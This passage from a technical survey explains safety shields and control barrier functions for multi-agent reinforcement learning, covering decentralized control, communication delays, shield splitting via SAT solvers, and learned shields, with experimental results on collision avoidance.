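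Co-observability resembles the product-set condition because one supervisor can block an unsafe event, just as one agent can prevent an unsafe joint action by leaving its own part off its list of allowed actions. But a supervisor can block one specific event, whereas an agent that removes "right" from its list rules out every joint action in which it moves right.

Supervisors can enforce more rules if they also reason about one another's uncertainty. A supervisor unsure whether to block an event may defer to another that would be certain if the event had to be blocked. Takai and Kumar (2024), in *Nonexistence of Upper Bound to Inferencing Level in Decentralized Discrete Event Control*, prove that each additional level of this reasoning makes more rules enforceable, and that no fixed number of levels is enough for all of them.

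### When the agents' information is ordered

The dictation proof fails if agent 1 also sees agent 2's signals, because agent 1 then knows which test applies. More generally, the problem becomes decidable if the agents can be ordered so that each sees everything the later ones see. In the "alike" and "different" example, agent 1 can tell the states apart and agent 2 cannot, so their information is ordered this way.

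A better-informed agent can work out what a less informed one will do, because it has all the information the other's rule uses. Berwanger and colleagues describe a method that first solves the problem as if the best-informed agent chose every action, then discards the solutions that the less informed agents could not carry out. If a solution exists, the method finds one with finite memory.

Even where the problem is decidable, solving it can be impractical. For n agents, the running time can grow as a tower of n exponentials, and Peterson and Reif showed that this growth is unavoidable in general. With three agents and an input of size 3, such a tower equals 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

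Berwanger and colleagues prove that the problem also stays decidable if the agents' order, from best to least informed, changes over time. The order may even disappear for a while, as long as it always returns and every agent can observe whatever determines success. Checking whether a model meets these conditions takes much less computation than solving it, so a designer can find out early whether a complete search is possible in principle.

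## Coordination through communication

So far, the agents have acted without exchanging messages. The simplest response is to let them communicate. If all agents report to a controller that checks the joint action before anyone moves, the team again has one decision-maker. This removes the product-set argument's premise that no agent learns another's choice before making its own.

The messages have to cover actions as well as states. Two robots that both see the whole corridor gain nothing from exchanging positions. They need to exchange their intended moves, or permission to move. Ballotta and Talak (2024), in *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays*, make a similar point about control barrier functions. If a single function h certifies the safety of the whole group, a robot needs every robot's state to compute h, and also every robot's action to compute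 how fast h is changing. It needs this information instantly, which may be infeasible in practice.

### Collision penalties and central shields

Before testing their central shield, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues checked whether penalizing collisions would be enough to prevent them. Two agents had to cross four small grid maps, and the researchers tried progressively larger penalties. Under independent Q-learning, where each agent learns the value of its own actions and ignores the other agent, larger penalties slowed the agents down but did not reliably prevent collisions after training. On two maps, the agents stopped trying to reach their targets. CQ-learning, which takes the other agent into account only where conflicts occur, needed much smaller penalties to make collisions rare, but it did not eliminate them. A penalty also can't protect agents during training, since they learn about it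 by colliding.

The researchers then combined CQ-learning with a central shield and, separately, with factored shields, each of which guards one part of the map. Neither version had any collisions.

| Map | Collisions, no shield | Steps, no shield | Steps, central shield | Steps, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
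| SUNY | 0.3 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

On three maps, the agents also reached their targets in fewer steps with a central shield than without one, possibly because the shield removed actions that destabilise learning. But the researchers could not build a central shield for more than two agents on these maps, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Shields that guard regions

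Factored shields avoid part of this growth. In the row of six cells, for example, one shield guards cells 1 to 3 and another guards cells 4 to 6. Each shield belongs to a region rather than to an agent, and agents pass from one to the next. At every step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It assigns each agent to the shield for its region. If an agent's move would cross a border, the algorithm turns the move into two requests, one to leave the old region and one to join the new one.
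2. Each shield checks the actions and requests in its own region and replaces any that are unsafe.
3. The algorithm compares the results. An agent crosses the border only if both shields approve, and otherwise stays where it is.

Suppose a blue robot stays in cell 3 while an orange robot requests a move there from cell 4. The right-hand shield can approve the departure because nothing in its region makes leaving dangerous. The left-hand shield rejects the arrival because the robots would collide, so the orange robot stays in cell 4.

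This rejection could cause a collision on the other side of the border if a grey robot moved from cell 5 to cell 4 in the same step, expecting the orange robot to leave. The right-hand shield must allow for both outcomes of a request to leave, as a single-agent shield allows for every possible gust of wind, so it holds the grey robot back even when the orange robot gets across. A central shield could let all the robots in a line move at once, but with factored shields, a robot following another across a border has to wait a step.

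In two further tasks, four agents had to reach assigned positions without colliding. The researchers used only factored shields, because four agents were too many for a central one. Over 20,000 training episodes of the antipodal task, agents without shields collided 14,419 times, while those with shields never did. In the other task, unshielded agents collided 207 times and shielded agents never did. The unshielded agents earned more reward in the antipodal task, but the penalty for a collision there was only one point, so they had little incentive to avoid one another.

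These results date from 2021 and involve few agents. Brorholt and colleagues note that factored shields save much computation only if very few agents ever interact. Each shield has to cover every combination of actions by the agents that may be in its region at once, so the computational problem returns when a region is crowded.

### Shields that merge and split

Fixed borders can also delay agents when there is plenty of room. In *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) let the borders move with the agents. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states the agent can reach in the next k steps. At every step, an algorithm groups the agents, for instance by position. Agents that come close together get one merged shield, which checks their joint action and splits again when they move apart. The algorithm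 computes a new shield when an agent tries to leave the covered states or when the k steps are over.

On grid maps with four agents, dynamic and factored shields both prevented every collision during training, but agents with dynamic shields needed fewer steps. Further experiments used teams of 4, 8 and 12 agents in a continuous space where agents have momentum. There were no collisions when the shields had a correct model of the agents' motion. Teams of 12 that had only a collision penalty averaged between 26 and 44 collisions, depending on the task and learning algorithm. A method based on control barrier functions was equally safe, but its agents earned slightly less reward in teams of 12.

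In a final experiment, the shields had to use a motion model learned from experience. The safety rate, a measure based on the share of time steps with collisions, stayed above 90% with up to eight agents. This is well short of a guarantee, since a 90% rate would mean a collision in one step out of ten. The agents also no longer had a brake in this experiment, so the learned model may not be the only cause of the collisions.

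Brorholt and colleagues object that a shield with a k-step lookahead does not ensure safety indefinitely. Suppose a robot in a single lane moves four cells per step, and each step of braking reduces its speed by one cell per step. Another robot is parked six cells ahead. If the first robot brakes immediately, it moves three cells, then two, then one, and hits the parked robot on the third step. A shield with a two-step lookahead finds no collision within two steps and permits the move. One step later, the robot is three cells away, and its new shield has no safe action left. The full backward calculation would have classified the earlier state as one where a collision was already unavoidable.

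Xiao and colleagues give a safety proof, but it does not show that each new shield starts from a state with a safe action. This gap does not matter for collisions on a grid where every robot can stop immediately, but if the robots have momentum, the shield must look far enough ahead for them to come to a safe stop.

The method also saves the least computation where agents most need to coordinate. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that if all the agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a single central shield.

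### Planning one after another

Agents can also plan in turn instead of choosing simultaneously. In *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2019), nearby agents share the paths they intend to follow for the next few steps. If two paths conflict, the agents correct them in order of priority. In the corridor, one robot can keep its plan to enter the gap, and the other adapts to that plan instead of allowing for every possible move.

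With fixed priorities, an agent could stay at the end of the queue forever. Raju and colleagues therefore change the order over time and prove that every agent reaches the top after a finite wait, which rules out livelock. With 50 agents on a 50 × 50 grid, correcting a path takes a few seconds per agent, whereas a central shield computed in advance is intractable for more than four agents on a 5 × 5 grid. A few seconds may be too long for robots that are already moving. Brorholt and colleagues add that the method requires deterministic motion and immediate communication.

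### What the messages have to deliver

A central shield's guarantee holds on a real network only if the information reaches the shield in time to correct the joint action and the correction reaches the agents before they act. The information must also be complete. If the shield receives only the right-hand robot's plan to enter the gap, it cannot determine whether the left-hand robot is about to enter too. It can still approve the move if it controls the left-hand robot and its order to wait is certain to arrive.

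An agent that announces an action must also carry it out. If a robot announces that it will wait and then changes its plan, the other robot has based its decision on a false assumption, even though the message arrived promptly and intact.

### When messages are late

Late information is dangerous because the other agents may have moved since they sent it. On an open grid with the usual five actions, a robot whose exact position was known k steps ago may now be in any of 2k² + 2k + 1 cells, which is 5 cells after one step and 25 after three. A shield can stay sound by allowing for all of these cells, but as the delay grows, it can soon permit very few actions.

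*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) describes how to compute a shield for a known delay. The algorithm starts with the ordinary safety game and increases the delay step by step, removing states from which the agent can no longer guarantee safety. A state lost at one delay is also lost at every longer delay. These shields need memory because the agent must account for its actions since the last observation. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, tests such shields on a grid and in a driving simulator. An agent in a team has a harder task because it can remember its own recent actions but not those of its teammates.

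Delay also tends to grow with the size of the group. Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm*, simulate drones that take turns on one radio channel. With 5 milliseconds per turn, a full round takes 125 milliseconds for 25 drones and half a second for 100. Each drone has a safety filter based on a control barrier function. The filter tries to keep drones 0.70 metres apart, and a collision means that they come within 0.30 metres. If two drones approach each other at speed v, they use up this margin in

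(0.70 − 0.30) / v

seconds. At the speeds of the first collisions, about 4 to 5 metres per second, that is 80 to 100 milliseconds.

The researchers varied the length of a turn to compare swarms of different sizes at the same delay. There were no collisions with rounds of up to 125 milliseconds. At 250 milliseconds, 7% of the drones collided in swarms of 25, 48% in swarms of 50 and 95% in swarms of 100. Without delay, none did, even though the measurements were noisy. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the simulation drew a new measurement error every 10 milliseconds. When each error lasted until the next message, as it would on a real receiver, 48% of the drones in a swarm of 100 collided at 125 milliseconds. Where drones did collide, the percentages are only a rough guide to real losses, because drones in the simulation kept flying after a collision.

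Predicting the neighbours' current positions reduced collisions. At 250 milliseconds, a straight-line prediction from each neighbour's last four messages cut the share of colliding drones in swarms of 50 from 48% to 3%, and a small neural network cut it to zero. With 100 drones and rounds of half a second, however, the share was still 83% using the straight-line prediction and 9% using the network. Prediction also introduces errors, so Mikołajczyk and colleagues recommend it only when the delay is long enough to cause collisions without it.

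When the researchers increased the safety distance from 0.70 to 0.90 metres, the share of colliding drones in swarms of 50 rose from 48% to 72%. The drones could not stay that far apart while passing through a gate 2.31 metres wide, so the filter had to relax its constraints where the drones were most crowded.

Larger safety margins may help a shield cope with delayed messages between cars on a highway. In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) train cars with delayed messages and widen the shield's margins to allow for the delay. In simulation with a delay of two steps, this system had 2 collisions, compared with 15 for a shielded system that ignores delay and 42 for the new system without its shield. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the margins. The system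 had no collisions in tests on small physical cars, but messages between those cars took only 10 to 20 milliseconds, and Smith and colleagues give a figure of 50 to 200 milliseconds for production networks. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, two cars closing at 30 metres per second get 6 metres nearer before a message arrives.

Even imperfect communication can be useful. In the same study, the shield overrode 11.4% of the cars' actions when the cars exchanged messages and 18.7% when they did not.

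### When messages are lost

If messages can disappear, an agent needs a default action for when it hears nothing. Waiting for permission is a safe default in the corridor, but it does not make every order safe. Suppose two robots stand side by side and the controller tells both to go left. If only the robot behind receives the order, it moves into the robot in front. In general, if the controller orders the joint action (a₁, …, aₙ), each order may get lost independently, and dᵢ is agent i's default, then the team is safe only if

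{a₁, d₁} × … × {aₙ, dₙ} ⊆ Safe(s).

Any joint action the controller orders must remain safe even if some agents miss the message. This is the product-set condition applied to a single order. The controller can still choose a different joint action at every step, which gives it more freedom than fixed local lists would.

*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos, 2026) describes a system that limits its reliance on unreliable messages by dividing the robots into four groups. Each group has a coordinator that always knows its own robots' positions and chooses their joint action. When messages between groups are lost, a neural network estimates the missing positions. With 100 robots, the system needs at most 300 transmissions between groups per step, compared with 9,900 if every robot sent its data to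 every other robot.

A safety filter in each group searches for a safe joint action that changes as few robots' moves as possible. It checks the moves of the group's robots together and requires them to avoid every cell that a neighbouring group's robot could reach in the next step. If the filter finds no safe joint action within its search limits, the whole group waits.

Sun and colleagues prove that a joint action that passes this check causes no collision with another group in the next step, whatever that group does. The proof requires the neighbours' exact current positions. When a message is missing, the filter uses the network's estimate instead, and an error of one cell can invalidate the check. In simulations with 40 to 100 robots and 20% of messages lost, they observed no collisions in 100 episodes for each team size, and the filter changed fewer than 8% of the robots' moves. Even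 if collisions occurred in about 3% of episodes, a run of 100 could still contain none. They also tested task completion with 40% and 60% of messages lost, but report collision rates only for 20%.

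## Splitting a central shield into local shields

A designer can compute a central shield before deployment, split it into local shields and install one in each agent. The agents then need no messages at run time, so a late or lost message cannot cause a failure. The designer uses the central shield only before deployment, to identify which joint actions are safe in each state and choose the actions each local shield allows accordingly.

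In 2022, Melcer and colleagues computed a central shield first and then split it into local shields, because searching directly for local shields is hard and may be undecidable. If the first step shows that no central shield exists, the search can stop there, because any safe set of local shields would together act as a central shield.

The simplest split prescribes a single joint action for each situation. This leaves the agents nothing to learn, so Melcer and colleagues use it only as a starting point.

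### Adding one action at a time

Their 2022 algorithm is for agents that all receive the same safety-relevant information. For each internal state of the central shield, and each observation that can occur there, it does the following:

1. It picks any safe joint action and puts each agent's part of it on that agent's list.
2. It takes an action that is not yet on some agent's list and works out which new joint actions it would allow, given the actions already on the other agents' lists.
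3. It adds the action if all these joint actions are safe and the agents could still identify the shield's next internal state from their next observation. Otherwise it rejects the action.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has considered every action of every agent.

When one empty cell separates robot 1, on the left of the corridor, from robot 2, on the right, (right, left) is the only unsafe entry in the 3 × 3 table of joint actions. Suppose the algorithm starts from (stay, stay) and processes robot 1 first.

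| Candidate | New joint actions | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1: left | (left, stay) | add |
| Robot 1: right | (right, stay) | add |
| Robot 2: left | (left, left), (stay, left), (right, left) | reject |
| Robot 2: right | (left, right), (stay, right), (right, right) | add |

Robot 1 ends up with all three actions and robot 2 with "stay" and "right", which makes six joint actions. When the algorithm considered "right" for robot 1, robot 2 could only stay, so entering the gap was safe. When it later considered "left" for robot 2, robot 1 was already free to enter, so it rejected "left". Robot 1 has what Melcer and colleagues call the right of way. If the algorithm had considered robot 2 first, robot 2 would have it.

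The agent without the right of way has to accommodate any action the other is allowed to take, but it always has at least one action available. Its part of the starting joint action stays on its list, and the algorithm rejects any addition that would make that action unsafe.

Melcer (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments*, compares this to a stop sign, where drivers know in advance who goes first. Here the algorithm sets the order, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. The order can differ between states, so robot 1 may have priority in one state and robot 2 in another. All the local shields must therefore come from the same run of the algorithm, or both robots might have the right of way in the same state.

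### What the starting point decides

The result also depends on the starting joint action. Suppose two robots stand side by side, with robot 1 on the left, away from the walls, and may not swap cells. Starting from (stay, stay), the algorithm lets robot 1 go left or stay and robot 2 stay or go right, which makes four joint actions. Starting from (left, left), it lets robot 1 only go left, because robot 2 may be moving left into it. Robot 2 can take all three actions, which makes three joint actions. No further action can safely be added to either result, even the smaller one.

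The algorithm also doesn't use rewards. When two agents want the same free cell, which of them may enter depends only on the order, regardless of which choice earns the team more. Adalat and colleagues object to splitting because the algorithm may drop the best safe joint action.

Melcer and colleagues prove that the local shields permit exactly what the central shield permits if the central shield is unambiguous and its safe joint actions form a product set in every situation. In all other cases, they prove only that the local shields permit at least as much as the trivial solution.

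The test for the next internal state makes no difference in the corridor, but it does in the paper's own 3 × 3 example. There the algorithm rejects one action because it may lead to an unsafe state and another only because the agents could lose track of the shield's internal state. Four of the nine joint actions remain.

### Results when the agents share a view

Melcer and colleagues tested the split shields on four grid maps, from 8 × 10 to 10 × 23 cells, where two agents must reach their targets without colliding or swapping cells. The team earns 100 points for each agent that arrives and loses a point for most other steps. The shield uses only the agents' relative position, so one shield works for all four maps. Each agent has five actions, which gives 25 joint actions. The central shield allows an average of 23.30 of these, and 22.07 remain after splitting. The agents trained for 2.5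 million steps, in ten separate runs per setting.

| Start | Map | Return, central shield | Return, local shields | Return, no shield | Collisions in 100 tests, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | ISR | 90.4 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | MIT | 72.0 | 71.6 | 72.8 | 0 |
| Fixed | Pentagon | 89.0 | 82.0 | 89.7 | 4.8 |
| Fixed | SUNY | 83.3 | 86.6 | 86.2 | 0 |
| Random | ISR | 78.6 | 76.1 | 83.6 | 2.0 |
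| Random | MIT | 82.6 | 83.2 | 81.4 | 0.4 |
| Random | Pentagon | 88.4 | 80.3 | 89.1 | 0.9 |
| Random | SUNY | 78.1 | 73.1 | 77.3 | 0.4 |

No collisions occurred with either kind of shield. The local shields lowered the agents' scores most on the Pentagon map, by about 7 or 8 points, although the runs there varied a lot. On the other maps, the differences are small and in both directions.

The collision counts somewhat overstate how unsafe the trained agents were without shields, because agents still acted at random 5% of the time during the tests. In 2024, Melcer and colleagues repeated the experiment without random moves in the tests, and the unshielded agents still had 4.0 collisions in 100 episodes on the ISR map with fixed starts, not counting collisions during training.

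The shields made a larger difference in a task with momentum. Two particles on an open grid have to get past each other without colliding or ending up more than ten cells apart in either direction. An action changes a particle's velocity, so a move can make a collision unavoidable several steps before it happens. In one version of the task, the agents observed only relative positions, while their shields computed the relative velocity from successive positions. With random starts, agents without shields averaged 33.2 points and broke the safety rule 115.7 times in 100 test episodes. Agents with local shields averaged 80.5 and never broke it. Agents with the central shield averaged only 70.8, although it permits slightly more joint actions on average (21.67, against 20.81 for the local shields). When the agents could also observe velocities, they averaged 94.6 with either kind of shield and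 93.7 without one.

Agents that trained under a shield also came to rely on it. In the version without velocities, agents that trained with local shields and were tested without them broke the rule about 235 times in 100 episodes, twice as often as agents that had trained without shields. A designer who adds a shield for training therefore has to keep it in place afterwards.

### What splitting does not solve

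Splitting removes the need for messages, but it still requires computing the central shield first. For the grid maps, computing the central shield took about five minutes on a laptop, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds. Before the researchers removed duplicate and unreachable states, the grid shield had 71,130 states and the momentum shield had 170,348, each for only two agents. Because splitting starts from a central shield, it does not avoid state explosion, the exponential growth of central shields with the number of agents. The splitting algorithm's running time grows only in proportion to the number of state and observation pairs, but that helps little when the central shield is too large to compute. All the experiments with split shields in the 2022 and 2024 papers use two agents.

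Any mistake in the model also carries over to the local shields. Melcer and colleagues report that they wrote several versions of their models, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate ones. Such mistakes are hard to notice because the algorithm still produces local shields and the proof still holds for the wrong model.

### Choosing product sets for agents with different views

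When agents have different views, the designer has to intersect each agent's agreed lists across all the states that look alike to that agent, and the result may be empty. The product sets for different states therefore have to be chosen so that these intersections are not empty. The 2022 algorithm cannot ensure this because it deals with one situation at a time.

The 2024 method of Melcer and colleagues first finds all the maximal safe product sets for each state, meaning those to which no local action can be added safely. It doesn't need smaller sets, because if a choice of smaller sets works, replacing each with a maximal set that contains it cannot shrink the intersections, so the new choice also works.

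To find them, the algorithm begins with the unrestricted lists and goes through the unsafe joint actions one by one. It replaces each product set that contains the unsafe joint action with smaller sets, each of which leaves out one agent's part of that joint action. For the robots standing side by side, the unsafe joint actions are (stay, left), (right, stay) and (right, left). The algorithm excludes (stay, left) by creating one set without "stay" for robot 1 and another without "left" for robot 2, then splits both sets further to exclude the other two joint actions. After it discards every set that lies inside another, three sets remain.

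| Robot 1 may | Robot 2 may | Joint actions |
|---|---|---|
| go left | go left, stay or go right | 3 |
| go left or stay | stay or go right | 4 |
| go left, stay or go right | go right | 3 |

States with the same safe joint actions have the same maximal product sets, so the algorithm can reuse the result.

The designer must now choose one product set for every state. In the "alike" and "different" example, where only agent 1 can tell the two states apart, half of the possible choices leave agent 2 with an empty list. If a model contained twenty separate pairs like this, a random choice would succeed about once in a million attempts. Trying every combination is also impractical, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of states.

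### Letting a SAT solver choose

Melcer and colleagues use a SAT solver to make this choice. A SAT solver takes a logical formula with true-or-false variables and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. The problem is NP-complete, so some formulas may take too long to solve, but current solvers handle many very large ones quickly.

The formula uses two kinds of variable. The variable x(s, P) is true if the solver chooses P for state s, where P = P₁ × … × Pₙ is one of the maximal safe product sets of s. The variable y(i, o, a) is true if local action a may appear on agent i's list for observation o. Three constraints connect the two kinds.

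- Every state gets one product set. For each s, exactly one x(s, P) is true.
- A choice rules out the actions it omits, whatever the agent observes in that state. For each agent i, each action a ∉ Pᵢ and each observation o that agent i may receive in s,

  x(s, P) ⇒ ¬y(i, o, a).

- No list is empty. For each agent i and observation o,

  y(i, o, a) is true for at least one a.

In the "alike" and "different" example, agent 2 has the same observation, o, in both states. If the solver chooses {0} × {0} for "alike", the middle constraint makes y(2, o, 1) false. Choosing {0} × {1} for "different" would also make y(2, o, 0) false, and agent 2 would have no action left. The solver must therefore choose {1} × {0} for "different", so agent 2 always plays 0, while agent 1 plays 0 in "alike" and 1 in "different".

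Melcer explains why it helps to solve this as one problem instead of having each agent reason for itself. Suppose agent 1 considers states A and C possible. If the true state is A, agent 2 considers A and B possible, and if it is C, agent 2 considers C and D possible. Agent 1 knows that the true state is neither B nor D, but agent 2 doesn't, and agent 2's choice depends on what agent 1 would do in those states. Agent 1 would then have to work out what it would believe in B and D, and so on. The formula includes all these states, so the solver can determine every list before the agents are deployed.

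The formulas are large but mostly easy to solve, since many of their clauses contain only one or two variables. For a 6 × 6 grid with 2,400 states, the formula has about 15,000 variables, and the split takes less than a tenth of a second. For the four grid maps, the model has 52,670 states and the formula has about 582,000 variables, but the split still takes less than a second. Computing the central shield often takes much longer than splitting it.

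### Why the method can miss a shield

If the solver finds no solution, safe local shields may still exist, because the formula requires non-empty lists even in places the team could avoid. Suppose two robots can enter either of two rooms. In room A, they always have enough information to act safely. In room B, they face "alike" and "different" situations that neither robot can tell apart. A central shield has access to the true state, so it lets the robots into both rooms. The solver then proves that no safe lists exist for room B. Local shields that blocked the door to room B would be safe, but the method doesn't include that option, because entering is safe under central control. A designer who spots the cause can mark the states in room B as bad and start again.

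A model that is too coarse can also prevent the method from finding a shield. To save states, a designer may treat all positions in which two agents are far apart as one state. Melcer and colleagues suggest that a single state for all distances of ten cells or more works well on a grid, provided the model allows the agents to reappear eight or nine cells apart. But if one state covers every distance from two cells upwards, the agents may be in danger whenever they are in that state, and the method may find no shield. The designer then has to refine the model. Simplifying is less of a problem where it only adds possibilities. For example, the model for the Flashlight environment does not record the light's charge, but assumes that switching the light on may fail at any time.

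When the current observation is not enough, the method can treat an agent's last two observations as one, which is sometimes sufficient. For each state, the algorithm follows the model's transitions to find which pairs of observations an agent may have received on the way there, with a separate case for the first step, when there is only one observation. It then builds and solves the same formula with pairs in place of single observations. At run time, each agent only has to remember its previous observation.

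In the momentum task, the method finds a shield only when agents remember past observations, because an agent that observes only positions cannot tell a slow approach from a fast one. However, each further step of history sharply increases the number of variables and the computing time. On the 6 × 6 grid, one remembered observation increases the number of variables from 15,000 to 603,000 and the time for the split to 3 seconds. Two remembered observations require 25.8 million variables and about four and a half minutes. An alternative is to derive the memory from a plan that all agents share, as Yang and Yoshida do.

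### Results when the agents see different things

Melcer and colleagues tested the method in two new environments, again with two agents. In Nearby-Obs, the agents cross the same four maps as before but see each other only within two steps. Even an arbitrary choice of product sets gives a working shield here. On the ISR map with random starts, agents averaged 61.1 points with arbitrarily chosen product sets, 45.0 with product sets from the solver, and 61.8 under a central shield. Without a shield, they averaged 5.6 points, with 113 collisions in 100 test episodes. The solver looks for any safe combination of product sets and ignores rewards, so whether its shield scores higher or lower than an arbitrary one is a matter of luck.

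Shields did not make every map learnable. On SUNY with random starts, every run scored −49.0 with or without a shield, presumably because the agents never reached their targets.

In Flashlight, where agents see only adjacent squares unless they switch on their lights, only the solver found local shields. The table gives average returns with random starts, and the last column also gives the number of safety violations in 100 test episodes.

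| Grid | Steps to recharge | Local shields, no history | Local shields, one step of history | Central shield | No shield (violations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 6 × 6 | 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |
| 10 × 10 | 2 | −52.4 | 57.2 | 16.9 | 43.2 (6.9) |
| 10 × 10 | 3 | −109.6 | 38.1 | 14.5 | 18.3 (9.3) |
| 10 × 10 | 4 | −171.7 | −55.1 | 38.9 | 49.8 (6.4) |

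The agents do worse when the light takes longer to recharge, because each spends more time not knowing where the other is. One step of history raises the average in every row. A second step raises it further on the small grid, from 30.0 to 62.9 for a recharge time of six.

On the small grid, unshielded agents earn more reward than agents with local shields, and they break the safety rule in at most about one episode in fourteen. Whether the safety guarantee is worth the lost reward depends on how much damage a collision does.

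More surprisingly, on the large grid with a recharge time of two, local shields with one step of history led to an average of 57.2 and the central shield to only 16.9, although the central shield blocks no safe joint action. Agents also did better with local shields than with a central one in the 2022 momentum task. Melcer and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the momentum task, but not for Flashlight. The agents learn separately, each from its own observations. A local shield always permits the same actions for the same observation, so an agent can learn which actions it has. A central shield may permit an action at one moment and replace it at the next because of something the agent cannot see, such as the other agent's move. To the agent, the environment seems to keep changing, which makes learning harder.

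The explanation is plausible, but the papers do not test it, and the pattern is not consistent. On the 10 × 10 grid with a recharge time of four, the central shield performed far better. With fixed starts and a recharge time of two, its average was also higher, at 55.3 against 45.7. Each average comes from ten runs, and the runs under the central shield varied widely. The results do show that a more permissive shield doesn't always lead to better learning.

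### Learning a shield without a model

All these methods need a model and a safety rule before training starts. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, requires neither. The agents learn from experience which joint actions are unsafe, and the only safety information they receive is whether their last joint action broke the rule.

For each agent i, a neural network computes a safety value Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) between 0 and 1 for each local action, and the agent's list contains the actions with a value above 0.5. Training works on joint actions, whose value is

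F(s, a) = max( D(s, a), minᵢ Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) ),

where D is another network that sees the whole joint action. The training target for F is 1 if the joint action was safe and close to 0 if it broke the rule.

The formula builds in the product-set condition because F can never be lower than the smallest of the agents' values. If F is close to 0 for an unsafe joint action, at least one agent must have a value close to 0 and leave its part off its list. But an agent's low value need not make F low, because D can raise F. Suppose robot 2 has learned to give way in the corridor, so "left" is off its list. The joint action (stay, left) is still safe, so its target is 1, and D can supply that 1 without putting "left" back on the list. If D supplied every high value, however, little in training would keep more than one action on each list, so the training includes a small penalty for a high D where the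 agents' own values are already high.

The method divides each agent's values by that agent's largest value so that no list is ever empty. The best action then always has the value 1, even before the network has learned anything.

Learning the shield and the behaviour at the same time can also make the calculations break down. During training, an agent's most probable action could become about 10²⁰⁰ times as likely as the next. If the shield then learned that this action was unsafe, the agent had to switch to one with a probability of practically zero. The researchers therefore limit how far apart the probabilities can get.

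They tested the method on the ISR grid map and in two small kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked, where two cooks prepare soup without bumping into each other. Over ten trials, the number of unsafe actions per episode fell to zero in every environment. On the grid, agents without a shield first learned to collide on purpose, because a collision ended the episode and they lost a point for every further step. The learned shield prevented this. In the kitchens, unshielded cooks were still colliding late in training, and cooks with a large penalty for collisions learned nothing useful. Cooks with a learned shield earned almost as much reward as the unshielded ones.

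The method does not guarantee safety during training, because the shield learns what is unsafe from violations. After training, safety still depends on the networks being right about joint actions that the agents may never have tried. Melcer writes that without a model, designers can prevent violations only on a "best-effort" basis. The method also requires every agent to see the full state, and every state to have a safe action. A car moving too fast to stop has no safe action, so the method cannot yet handle tasks with momentum. Melcer and colleagues doubt that simply adding memory to the networks would be a sound way to handle partial observation.

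### Learned barrier functions for many robots

Splitting also depends on a finite model, and it has been tried only with pairs of agents. For larger groups of robots in continuous space, researchers have turned to control barrier functions, which limit how fast robots may approach danger. The joint-action problem arises here too. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) points out that the constraint on one robot's action depends on its neighbour's action, so the robots cannot solve it separately. The paper jointly trains a controller, which every robot runs on local information, and the barrier function that is supposed to certify it.

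Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) develop the theory behind this approach in *GCBF+*. They treat the robots as a graph, with links between those close enough to affect each other, and compute the barrier function for each robot from its neighbourhood. They prove that a single function that meets the barrier condition keeps a group of any size safe. This avoids the state explosion of a central shield because it doesn't require listing the joint states of the whole group. In experiments, drones exchanged positions and docked on a moving target.

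The proof applies to a function that meets the condition everywhere, but a neural network supplies only a candidate. Training reduces the candidate's errors on situations in the training data but does not rule out errors elsewhere. The theory also needs a limit on which robots can endanger each other, and *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) assumes that only neighbours within a certain distance affect a robot's safety. The corridor robots that see one cell ahead would violate this assumption, because robots outside each other's view can still collide.

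Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, extend the approach to robots whose dynamics are unknown. Let h(x) be positive if state x breaks the safety rule, and let x₀, x₁, x₂, … be the states that follow from x under the robots' present policy. They define

V(x) = max h(xₖ) over all k ≥ 0,

the worst value the robots will ever reach from x. If V(x) is zero or less, the present policy never breaks the rule from there. The states with this property play the same role as the winning region of a shield, except that they belong to one particular policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that V is a valid barrier function in discrete time. Since it describes what happens under a policy, the robots can estimate it from experience, without a model. Training then alternates between improving the policy's task performance and, whenever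 it violates the barrier condition, correcting the violation.

In tasks from three simulators, this gave safety rates near 100%, as high as those of the most cautious methods in the comparison, and task performance similar to that of methods that ignored safety. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports no violations in standard benchmarks. These results are strong, but they cover only the states reached in testing, whereas a classical shield rules out violations in every state the model covers.

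Learned barrier functions also do not solve the problem of deadlock. Zhang and colleagues note that a filter that makes the smallest correction at each moment can lead robots into one. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) uses the GCBF+ controller for large groups but leaves obstacles out of its scalability tests, because the controller is known to deadlock when they are present.

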